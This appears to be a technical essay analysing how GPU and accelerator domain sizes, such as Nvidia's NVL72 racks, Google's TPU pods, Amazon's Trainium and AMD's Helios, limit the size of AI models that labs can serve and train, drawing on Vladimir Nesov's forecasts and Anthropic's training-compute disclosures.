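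The step from the H100 server to the GB200 rack raised the limit 21-fold, mostly because the domain had nine times as many GPUs. The next two changes came from memory capacity and speed, so a forecast based only on the number of GPUs per domain would have missed them. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so there is time to read only one rack's memory and the limit falls. Vera Rubin has the same capacity as the GB300 but reads it 2.75 times as fast, which quadruples the limit.

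The limits also depend heavily on the target speed. Epoch AI assumes a minimum of 35 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, Nesov's formula allows six GB200 racks (83 trillion parameters), three GB300 racks (62 trillion) or twelve Vera Rubin racks (248 trillion). A GB300 rack with full memory can't meet a target above 83 tokens per second.

Assuming three accepted tokens per pass is also generous, since DeepSeek-V3's drafting made generation only 1.8 times as fast. With 1.8 tokens per pass and a target of 80 tokens per second, the limit for Vera Rubin falls from four racks to two, or 41 trillion parameters, and even a single full GB200 rack is slightly too slow. Nesov's formula also leaves out network delays and computation time, so he expects a system designed for 80 tokens per second to deliver perhaps 60.

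### How large a model labs can train

The second limit comes from training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and some ratio of tokens to active parameters gives the best result. Nesov estimates from published experiments that this ratio is about 120 for a model with 8x sparsity and 240 for one with 30x sparsity.

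For 2026 he assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is what 200,000 H100s can do in three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. If A is the number of active parameters, then

6 × A × 120A = 1.3 × 10²⁷

and A is about 1.3 trillion. At 8x sparsity the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total.

For later years the calculation needs another step, because Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of distinct training text exist. In 2028 a lab might use 2 × 10²⁸ operations. At 30x sparsity the best model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and need about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the available supply. Nesov divides this factor equally between training on the text 2.1 times and making the model 2.1 times as large, since 2.1 × 2.1 is about 4.5. The model then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

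| Year | Training operations | Sparsity | Model that training allows | Limit from domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8x | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
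| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 1,400 trillion | 1,700–2,900 trillion |

Domain size and training compute limited model size about equally in 2023. In 2024 domain size was clearly the tighter limit, because labs could train models three or four times as large as eight-GPU servers could serve quickly. From 2025 on, training compute is the tighter limit at the sparsity in the table.

Domain size still matters in 2026 and 2027, because it discourages labs from making their models sparser. With 30x sparsity, the 2026 model would have about 30 trillion parameters, too many for that year's racks. The 2027 model would have 96 trillion, over the limit of 83 trillion. Nesov expects 30x sparsity to fit comfortably only in 2028, with Kyber.

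A new kind of domain also has to be installed in large numbers before it changes what labs offer. Nesov suspects that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was about as large as his model for that year. GB200 racks were not yet widely available, and a model of 7.2 trillion parameters needs a pipeline of five eight-GPU B200 servers. One pass through that pipeline takes 68 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 44 tokens per second, even with three tokens per pass.

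In an earlier post in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough NVL72 racks, in mid to late 2026. The racks did arrive. Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks sold. But OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't check whether they grew as a result. GPT-4.5 is also a problem for the theory. Nesov has no explanation for why OpenAI never released a version trained to reason, even after it had racks that could have served one cheaply.

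### 2028 without Kyber

The forecast for 2028 assumes that labs can serve models on Kyber racks with 576 compute dies each. If Kyber doesn't ship until 2028, as SemiAnalysis reported, few labs will have many of these racks that year. The limits below are new calculations that apply Nesov's formula to the hardware that might be available instead.

Four Vera Rubin NVL72 racks have 4 × 20.7 TB of HBM, which limits the model to about 83 trillion parameters, roughly a third of the forecast. If Nvidia sells the two-die Rubin Ultra in racks of 72, and each die keeps the 192 GB that Nesov expects, the limit rises to 111 trillion. With two dies per package instead of four, a Kyber rack would have about 55 TB of HBM, so four racks could serve 221 trillion parameters and would no longer quite reach the forecast.

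A lab limited to 83 trillion total parameters could still use all its training compute by training a model with about 9 trillion active parameters and a sparsity of about 9x instead of 30x. Nesov estimates that 8x sparsity is equivalent to tripling the training compute of a dense model, and 30x to multiplying it by six. The delay would therefore reduce the 2028 model's effective compute by at most about half. The loss could be smaller, because sparser models need more training text, which Nesov expects to be scarce by then.

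Google's TPU 8i avoids the problem, at least in theory. Nesov estimates that each chip takes about 33 milliseconds to read its memory, so the pipeline can have only one pod. But a pod of 1,152 chips has 332 TB of HBM, enough for about 330 trillion parameters. With 1,024 active chips the limit is 295 trillion, well above 240 trillion. If a model this large needs 8-bit weights to work well, however, the limit falls to about 166 trillion even with all 1,152 chips.

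Nesov has since written that the delay would not change his forecast much. Besides the TPU 8i, he names Google's next TPU, Amazon's Trainium chips, a two-rack system from AMD and a group of four to eight Oberon racks as possible substitutes. Most of these don't exist yet, and SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship its eight-rack system in small numbers at most. Nesov doubts that any company except Google would build its main model around the TPU 8i as early as 2027. A late Kyber might therefore affect which companies can serve the largest models more than it affects how large those models are.

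### Anthropic's figures for training compute

The assumption about training compute now looks the least accurate. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of them had set new benchmark records. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which contains the disclosure, adds that many of the models used considerably less. Nesov's figure for a 2026 model is at least 13 times what most of these models used.

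The effect on model size is smaller, because size grows only with the square root of training compute. With 10²⁶ operations and Nesov's other assumptions, a model would have 370 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total. By his formula, two eight-GPU B200 servers could serve a model with just over 3 trillion parameters. If most leading models are that small, labs could have served them without 72-GPU racks, although the models would still run faster and more cheaply on the racks.

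Nesov replied the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure. He pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But he lowered his guesses. He now thinks that Anthropic trained its earlier Opus models with 16-bit arithmetic, which gets fewer operations out of each chip, and that the best ratio at 8x sparsity is about 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷, down from 6 × 10²⁷, for Anthropic's next larger model, which is due to start training in January 2027.

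He did not publish a new table of model sizes, but the new inputs are enough to calculate one. The last row assumes that his 2028 compute figure falls by a factor of four, as his 2027 figure did, and that the best ratio at 30x sparsity also halves.

| Model | Original forecast | With the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, 8x sparsity | 10 trillion | 7 trillion |
| 2027, 8x sparsity | 30 trillion | 16 trillion |
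| 2028, 30x sparsity | 240 trillion | about 100 trillion |

The 2026 figure changes least, because the lower ratio of text to parameters makes the model larger, which offsets much of the cut in compute. The 2028 model shrinks to less than half its original size, close to what 72-GPU racks can serve. If the lower figures are right, the Kyber delay would hardly affect the largest models of 2028.

Kaplan's data also leave it unclear how much labs gain from size at all. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first phase of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, and Kaplan credits the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

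These comparisons weaken the case that labs must build ever larger models. Domain size still matters, though, because a model has to generate huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, using the same kind of decoding that limits serving.

### Spreading the experts over several domains

Nesov's formula assumes that only pipeline traffic crosses between domains and that each layer's experts stay inside one domain. DeepSeek departed from this when it spread V3's experts over 40 servers for decode. If others can do the same with much larger models, HBM per domain is no longer a firm limit.

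Nesov acknowledges the DeepSeek example and describes his limits as soft. He doubts the method would work for the very largest models, because the slower network delays every layer. He also thinks labs would have little reason to try, because adding total parameters to an already sparse model improves it only slightly, not enough to justify slower or more expensive tokens.

Extending the earlier calculation for DeepSeek-V3 tests the first point. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has the same shape as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and represents each token as about 16,000 numbers. Suppose also that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and each token goes to nine experts. With 50 GB/s network cards like DeepSeek's, the exchanges for one pass take about 70 milliseconds, almost twice the 37.5 that Nesov allows. At Vera Rubin's 200 GB/s, they take about 17 milliseconds, and fixed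 delays add another two.

Serving a model of that shape across domains therefore looks feasible on new hardware. But the 2028 model has about 20 times as many active parameters as Llama. Nesov assumes that the list of numbers for each token grows at most with the square root of the number of active parameters. In the worst case, the list is 4.4 times as long, and the exchanges take about 77 milliseconds even at 200 GB/s.

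An operator could get back to about 19 milliseconds by processing a quarter as many tokens at once, but each reading of the weights would serve fewer tokens, so every token would cost more. Nesov is therefore probably right about a 240-trillion-parameter model at 80 tokens per second and a low price, but wrong if he means to rule out the method for models of 10 or 20 trillion parameters.

The same trade-off applies inside a TPU 8i pod, where each chip gets about 220 GB/s for an all-to-all exchange, compared with 1,800 GB/s in a Vera Rubin rack. The pod has enough memory for 330 trillion parameters, but it is uncertain how cheaply it could serve them at full speed.

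### Disputes over sparsity and data

Total size depends more on sparsity than on anything else in the forecast. Active parameters account for a factor of six in the 24-fold growth between 2026 and 2028, and the assumed move from 8x to 30x sparsity accounts for a factor of almost four. If sparsity stayed at 8x, the 2028 model would have about 75 trillion parameters and fit on four Vera Rubin racks.

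Critics of the forecast have questioned why leading American models should be as dense as Nesov assumes. DeepSeek-V3 already had 18x sparsity, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33x. Nesov answers that Chinese developers keep total parameters near one trillion to suit the small domains they have, and lack the compute to train and run models with more active parameters. When total size is fixed, a model with more active parameters is better, so a lab with more compute would choose lower sparsity. This is plausible, but American labs don't publish the figures that would confirm it.

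The returns to sparsity shrink as it increases. *Token economics* cites research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters was about as good as a dense model with 1.3 billion. The sparse model had far more total parameters, but this reduced the active ones by a factor of only about 3.5. The extra weights also take up HBM that could hold more users' caches, so a lab short of memory may decide that a sparsity of 15x or 20x is enough.

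The estimates of training data are just as uncertain. Some researchers expect the best ratio of text to parameters to rise as training runs grow, which would make models smaller than Nesov predicts. His December revision lowered the ratio, which made his predicted models larger. Doubling the ratio reduces the best model size by a factor of 1.4.

The assumed shortage of text matters more. Without it, the 2028 model in the original forecast would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 110 trillion in total. More than half of the 240 trillion comes from Nesov's expectation that labs will run out of text and make their models larger to compensate. A lab with enough usable video, computer-generated text or customer data would not need to make its model larger.

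### The cost of serving the largest models

Even a model that fits may be too expensive to offer. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains why model size stopped growing after GPT-4. Demand for AI services rose so quickly that running models became a large part of their total cost. It became cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of training compute alone. Meta, for example, used far more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B without making the model larger.

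Nesov replies that cost depends mainly on active parameters and KV caches. He thinks labs have little reason to keep total parameters far below the limit, since adding more costs little until they begin to slow the model down. He estimates that serving the 240-trillion-parameter model on Kyber racks would cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $46 per million output tokens. To keep 70% of its revenue after computing costs, the lab would have to charge about $14 and $70. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5, so the price would be high but comparable to what customers already pay.

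That estimate depends on how customers use the model. Nesov assumes that 98% of tokens are input, most of which the system has already processed and can reuse with little computation. He also assumes that the chips reach 60% of their peak arithmetic speed and 70% of their memory bandwidth. After Anthropic's disclosure, he suggested about 40% for both. At 40%, the costs rise to $3.75 and about $80, and the lab would lose money on output tokens at the original price. To keep the same margin, it would need to charge $21 to $25 per million input tokens and five times as much for output.

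Some customers would probably pay that for the most capable model, especially for work that would otherwise take an expert days. But at those prices a lab would have good reason to send most of its traffic to smaller models, as Epoch AI's account suggests. Part of the largest model's value might then come from generating answers that the lab uses to train cheaper models.

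## What a larger domain changes in training

Training can spread over many domains as long as little traffic passes between them, as Google's runs on several pods show. Domain size therefore limits model size less strictly in training than in service. It does affect how much of their time the chips spend calculating, how much text they must process in each step, and how fast a model can learn from its own answers.

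### Why tensor parallelism stays inside a domain

Splitting each matrix multiplication over t chips is worthwhile only if adding up their partial results takes less time than the arithmetic.

Take a dense layer of width h, in which each token is a list of h numbers and the feed-forward block is four times as wide. The layer has 12h² weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so each chip performs 24h² ÷ t operations. The layer also needs two all-reduces of h numbers, at two bytes per number. By the all-reduce formula given earlier, each chip sends 8h(t − 1) ÷ t bytes. If C is a chip's operations per second and W is the bytes it sends per second, then

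communication time ÷ computation time = (t − 1) × C ÷ (3 × h × W)

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. An H100 does about 1,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and sends 450 GB/s over NVLink, or 50 GB/s through a 400-gigabit network card. A GB200 does 2,500 TFLOP/s and sends 900 GB/s over NVLink.

| Group | Links | Communication ÷ computation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | NVLink | 0.3 |
| 16 H100s | 400 Gb/s network | 6 |
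| 8 GB200s | NVLink | 0.4 |
| 16 GB200s | NVLink | 0.8 |
| 64 GB200s | NVLink | 3.6 |

These ratios are for the forward pass. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, does twice as much arithmetic with the same amount of communication, so the ratios for a whole training step are a third lower.

If the chips can't overlap computation and communication, 16 H100s on the slow network take 2.7 times as long to finish a layer as eight H100s in one server. Software can reduce the delay by adding up results inside each server first, so that each network card exchanges only an eighth of the list. The ratio of communication time to computation time then drops from 6 to about 1, but the 16 GPUs still finish a layer only 1.3 times as fast as eight. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) recommends keeping tensor parallelism within one server.

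A 72-GPU rack allows larger groups than an eight-GPU server, but not nine times as large. From the H100 to the GB200, arithmetic speed rose 2.5-fold while NVLink bandwidth only doubled. At Llama's width, communication starts to take longer than computation at about 18 GPUs, and a group of 64 would need a model 3.6 times as wide to keep the two equal. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that very large groups should split each matrix by both rows and columns. The traffic per chip then falls with the square root of the group size instead of staying constant, but each layer needs more exchanges, so fixed delays add up faster.

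Engineers have often kept groups of eight GPUs even on the new racks. Deepak Narayanan, a researcher on large-scale training, says in lecture slides that Nvidia's dense Nemotron-4 340B ran on 6,144 H100s at 41% of their peak, with groups of eight and 12 pipeline stages. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, from the cloud company Nebius, gives an example for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model that also uses groups of eight, but only four stages. The pipeline could shrink mainly because each GB200 has more memory. Together, 32 of them have 6.1 TB, compared with 7.7 TB for the 96 H100s that held each copy of the model in the earlier run.

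### How small groups force large batches

The size of these groups also determines how many examples a large cluster must process in each step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s. Each copy of the model took 128 GPUs, with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs and a pipeline of 16 stages, so the cluster held 128 copies. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so the whole cluster processed 2,048 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens.

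Meta could not have gone much lower on that cluster without leaving GPUs idle. A pipeline of p stages needs at least p small batches in progress to give every stage something to do, and each small batch contains at least one sequence. If n GPUs work in groups of t, there are n ÷ (t × p) copies, and the smallest batch is

p × n ÷ (t × p) = n ÷ t sequences

With groups of 8 chips, Meta needed 16,384 ÷ 8 = 2,048 sequences. The pipeline's length cancels out, so changing it would not have helped. Larger groups need fewer sequences because all the chips in a group work on the same one. Groups of 16 would need 1,024 sequences, and groups of 64 only 256.

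The minimum batch size grows with the cluster. 100,000 H100s in groups of eight would need 12,500 sequences, or 102 million tokens, per step. About 40,000 GB200s can do the same amount of arithmetic, and in groups of 16 they would need 2,500 sequences, or 20 million tokens. The faster chip accounts for a factor of 2.5 in this fivefold reduction, and the wider group accounts for the remaining factor of two.

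Context parallelism can get around the minimum by splitting a single sequence over several groups of chips. Meta also used it, to train on texts of 131,072 tokens, each split 16 ways, but the same method could divide shorter sequences. The chips then have to exchange keys and values in each layer. In Meta's version, they wait for this exchange instead of overlapping it with arithmetic (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*).

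### Why a batch can be too large

Each training step estimates how the weights should change by averaging over many examples. The estimate from a single example is noisy, and averaging reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good, adding more examples to the step barely improves it. Those examples would be more useful in a later step, after the weights have changed.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula for this from earlier research:

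progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + s ÷ b)

where b is the batch size and s is the "critical batch size", which depends on how noisy the estimates are. When b equals s, a step makes half the greatest possible progress. Tripling the batch raises this to three quarters, so each token contributes only half as much as before. A lab with too large a batch therefore has to train on more text, and spend more computing power, to reach the same result.

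Nobody has published a reliable value of s for the largest models. The rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt gives about 9 million tokens for a dense model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. A newer rule, cited in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives about 28 million. Meta's batch of 16.8 million tokens lies between the two, so it may or may not have wasted some data.

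The critical batch size rises during training because, as the model improves, it takes more examples to reveal its remaining errors. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, then raised them to 8 million and later 16 million for efficiency, adding GPUs along the way. A lab that wants to use its whole cluster from the first day has more reason to choose wide groups, because the minimum batch of n ÷ t sequences is most wasteful early in training, when the critical batch size is smallest.

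### Idle time in the pipeline

A batch at the minimum still leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and empties. For a pipeline of p stages that handles m small batches,

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m)

where v is the number of separate pieces of the model on each GPU. With 16 stages, 16 small batches and one piece per GPU, the ratio is 15 ÷ 16, so the GPUs would be idle for almost half of the step. Engineers reduce this by giving each GPU several pieces from different parts of the model. A batch then passes through the pipeline several times, and every stage gets its first work sooner. Each Llama stage has about eight layers, so v can be at most about eight, which lowers the ratio to 12%. The price is more traffic between stages.

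Other schedules eliminate the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe one that needs at least 2p − 1 small batches and about twice the memory. Meta's layout would have needed at least 31 sequences per copy, or 33 million tokens per step, which would have increased the risk of wasting data.

With eight-GPU domains, Meta had little room to avoid this trade-off. Chu and colleagues at Meta explain that a shorter pipeline would have required more tensor parallelism, whose communication they could not overlap with computation. They also cut the model from 128 layers to 126 to suit the pipeline, because the first stage was short of memory and the last had too much work. When Meta doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs without enlarging the batch, each copy of the model had half as many sequences to process, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%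 of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate.

A larger domain could have recovered some of this loss. With groups of 16 GPUs and eight pipeline stages, a copy of the model would still take 128 GPUs, but the idle ratio would fall from 12% to about 5%. The gain would be useful but modest, and extra communication in the wider groups would offset part of it. For dense models of this size, a larger domain helps more by keeping batches small on very large clusters.

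### Mixture-of-experts models

Sparse models gain more from a larger domain than dense models do, because every mixture-of-experts layer needs all-to-all exchanges, which training repeats in the backward pass. On eight-GPU servers, DeepSeek overlapped most of this traffic with computation, but doing so reduced flexibility and left less capacity for arithmetic.

The best published result for a 72-GPU rack comes from its maker, NVIDIA. It reported in 2026 that 256 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI reached about a fifth with eight-GPU servers. Expanding NVIDIA's run to 1,024 GPUs kept 98.5% of the speed per GPU, so the network between racks hardly slowed it.

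Much of the gap between racks and servers may be due to software. NVIDIA's earlier result on GB200 racks was only 606 TFLOP/s, although those racks have the same number of GPUs and NVLink bandwidth as GB300 racks. On the GB300, better software raised speed 1.5-fold in six months, and a version written in JAX, another programming framework, reached only 1,025 TFLOP/s. Nobody has published a test that trains the same model with the same software on both kinds of domain.

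Bernadskiy and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect with an analytical model, which calculates training time from formulas. All six work for Lightmatter, which sells the optical technology they recommend. They modeled a 4.7-trillion-parameter mixture of experts with 120 layers, trained on 13 trillion tokens with 32,768 future GPUs, each capable of 8,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. They compared two domains, one with copper links and one with Lightmatter's optics, and varied the number of experts while keeping the amount of arithmetic constant.

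| | Copper | Optics |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per domain | 144 | 512 |
| Bandwidth per GPU, each way | 1.8 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Relative training time, 1 of 32 experts per token | 1.6 | 1 |
| Relative training time, 8 of 256 smaller experts per token | 2.7 | 1 |

The 2.7-fold speedup that Lightmatter advertises combines the effects of higher bandwidth and a larger domain. When both systems had 512 GPUs per domain, the higher bandwidth alone made training 1.4 times as fast with 32 experts and 1.3 times as fast with 256. Dividing this out leaves a speedup from domain size of about 1.1 times with 32 large experts and 2.1 times with 256 small ones. Most recent large models are closer to the 256-expert case.

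The bandwidth part is easy to check with the ratio for tensor parallelism. The study splits layers 12,288 numbers wide over groups of 16 GPUs, so communication over a whole step takes 1.3 times as long as computation if the links are copper and 0.6 times as long if they are optical. If communication and computation did not overlap, a step would take about 1.4 times as long with copper as with optics, which matches the study's result for large experts.

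The part due to domain size is less certain, because the study's layout happens to suit the optical system. A complete set of experts always occupies 32 groups of 16 GPUs, which fills the 512-GPU optical domain, while the copper domain has room for only nine groups. The study uses this layout for both systems and includes no search for one that suits 144 GPUs better. Engineers with a smaller domain could also restrict where tokens go, as DeepSeek did. The advantage of the larger domain is therefore probably less than 2.1.

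### Reinforcement learning runs at decode speed

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a sequence at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes answers to problems. Software or another model then scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make good ones more likely. Writing the answers is decode, so everything that limits decode also limits this part of training.

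Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but about as much time. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,500 tokens per second when training V3 and generated about 1,850 per second in production. At those rates, a lab that trained once on every generated token would spend nearly half its GPU time on generation. That share would rise if the lab discarded many of the generated answers or wanted them faster.

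Long answers also delay the next update. An answer of 100,000 tokens takes 67 minutes at 25 tokens per second and 13 minutes at 125. If each round of answers had to finish before the next began, three months would allow about 1,900 rounds at the lower speed and 9,700 at the higher one, even if scoring and training took no time. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, a 72-GPU rack had little advantage over eight-GPU servers at the lower speed but a large one at the higher speed. The rack is therefore much more useful to a lab that wants many quick rounds than to one that can use fewer, larger rounds.

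Labs can reduce the time GPUs spend waiting by letting the model start new answers while it finishes long ones. Training then uses some answers generated by an older version of the model. If the versions differ too much, those answers poorly reflect what the current model would do.

Large domains also leave more memory per GPU for long answers, since they store the weights only once. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, or 7 GB for a 100,000-token answer. After loading the weights at 8 bits, a server with eight B300s has room for 233 such answers, or 29 per GPU. A GB300 rack has room for about 2,870, or 40 per GPU. The difference would be larger for a model that nearly fills the server.

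There is some direct evidence that this matters in practice. The 20% speedup Nvidia got by keeping Nemotron 3 Ultra's expert groups inside single racks came during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning continues to take up a larger share of training, as Kaplan's account of recent Claude models suggests it might, decode speed will matter more to the cost of training a model as well as serving it.

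### How large a training run can get

Even with perfect software, adding GPUs to a training run eventually stops helping much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated this limit with a simulation that tries every way of splitting a model over a cluster and finds the smallest cluster that can finish training in three months. They set the limit at the run size where the GPUs fall below 80% of the speed that a single GPU can sustain.

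In the main case, the cluster uses eight-GPU H100 servers joined by InfiniBand. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. The simulation ignores failures and sends each token to one expert, so its results for sparse models are optimistic. The ceilings below are in total operations.

| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
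|---|---|---|
| A100, domain of 8 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, domain of 8 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, domain of 8, delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, NVLink between all GPUs and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The ceiling is lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because arithmetic speed grew faster than bandwidth. Putting every H100 in one domain raises the ceiling 20-fold for a dense model. After that, fixed delays become the limit, and more bandwidth helps little.

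Those delays also set an absolute limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A model with L layers has to perform at least 4L matrix multiplications in sequence per training step, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange between chips. A model with N parameters needs 20N ÷ B steps for a batch of B tokens. All of these have to fit into the training time T, so

N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × 9 microseconds)

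With three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch and 120 layers, N is about 400 trillion, which corresponds to a limit of 2 × 10³¹ operations that adding GPUs cannot raise.

The paper's main case was already out of date for the newest hardware by 2025, when 72-GPU racks began to replace eight-GPU servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also give a simpler formula that treats a whole domain as one large chip. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, the formula makes the ceiling proportional to

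n² × B⁴ × M² ÷ C⁴

where n is the number of GPUs per domain and, for each GPU, B is now the bandwidth of its network card, M its memory bandwidth and C its arithmetic speed. Going from 8 to 72 GPUs therefore raises the ceiling 81-fold if nothing else changes. Starting from 2 × 10²⁸ for H100 servers, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁸ for eight-GPU B300 servers, 2 × 10²⁹ for GB200 racks and 4 × 10³⁰ for GB300 racks, whose network cards are twice as fast as the GB200's.

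These figures are rough, since a 20% error in network bandwidth would change the result by a factor of two. They still suggest that the GB300 rack removes most of the bandwidth problem. By the paper's estimate, fixed delays begin to slow training at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, so a domain larger than 72 GPUs would not raise that limit much unless the delays also fell.

Labs' training runs are still far below these ceilings. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about three years. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next larger model, 1.5 × 10²⁷, is less than a tenth of that. By the paper's standard, even eight-GPU domains would be large enough for such a run, although the paper doesn't count the extra traffic of models that send each token to eight experts.

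Current practice also differs from the paper's assumption of 20 training tokens per parameter. Nesov estimates that sparse models should train on 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter. Training on more text requires more steps in the same three months, which lowers the latency wall proportionally, to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 7 × 10³⁰ operations for a dense model trained at those ratios.

Larger batches raise the ceiling on the size of a training run, and uncertainty about the usable batch size affects the estimate more than anything else. Epoch AI's estimate of the ceiling for eight-GPU H100 servers rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations under the newer rule for critical batch size, which gives 28 million tokens for Llama. A more favorable rule, from DeepSeek's early research, raises it to 3 × 10³³. Learning how large a batch can usefully be might therefore help very large training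 runs as much as replacing every server with a rack. Money could run out first, though, because at September 2024 rental prices a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

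## The systems compared, and how to measure the trend

Amazon, AMD and Microsoft also build domains of dozens to thousands of accelerators. Including them gives enough systems to estimate how fast domains are growing, though the estimate varies widely with the company, the years and the unit used.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, and calls its larger domains UltraServers. The first, introduced in December 2024, joins four servers of 16 chips each, according to Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024). Bandwidth within this domain is uneven. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists 1,024 GB/s of link bandwidth for each chip inside its own server, which is a 4 × 4 torus, but only 256 GB/s to its counterparts in the other three servers. Both figures appear to add the two directions together, as Nvidia's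 do.

Trainium3, on general sale since December 2025, uses switches instead. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists domains of 64 and 144 chips. The larger one has 36 servers of four chips each. A first layer of switches connects the chips within each server, and a second layer connects the servers. AWS made the change for mixture-of-experts models and fast decoding. Google dropped the torus from its TPU 8i inference chip for similar reasons.

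智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report from Amazon's December conference, says that the next generation, Trainium4, will have much larger domains of up to 1,152 chips and launch in the second half of 2027. Each chip should have twice Trainium3's memory capacity and link bandwidth, and five times its memory bandwidth. A full domain would have 332 TB of HBM, as much as a TPU 8i pod. By Nesov's formula, that is enough for the 240-trillion-parameter model he forecast for 2028, without Nvidia's delayed Kyber racks.

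The domain size comes from that one report alone. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) confirms the chip's date and targets but gives no domain size. Whose links Trainium4 will use is also unclear. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced that AWS would build NVLink technology into Trainium4 systems, while 智东西 attributes the doubled bandwidth to NeuronLink, Amazon's own link. Demand looks solid either way, since Amazon says OpenAI has committed to using two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027.

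### AMD's Helios and the UALink standard

AMD's Helios is a close counterpart to Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. It has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, and six switch trays put every GPU one switch away from every other, according to an AMD brochure. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* reports that each GPU has the same link bandwidth as Nvidia's Rubin, 1.8 TB/s each way, and 50% more HBM, 432 GB instead of 288 GB. AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, came in servers of eight, so AMD's domain also grew ninefold in one generation.

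Helios has 50% more memory than Vera Rubin, but this raises the limit on model size by only 12%, from 83 trillion parameters to 93 trillion. An MI455X takes 18.5 milliseconds to read all its HBM, compared with 13 for a Rubin. By Nesov's formula, a pipeline at his target speed can therefore have only three Helios racks, compared with four of Nvidia's.

Helios connects its GPUs with UALink, the open rival to NVLink. In this rack, UALink runs over Ethernet. According to TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, the open standard gives other companies a chance to supply the chips. UALink supports up to 1,024 accelerators per domain, 14 times as many as AMD has connected with it so far.

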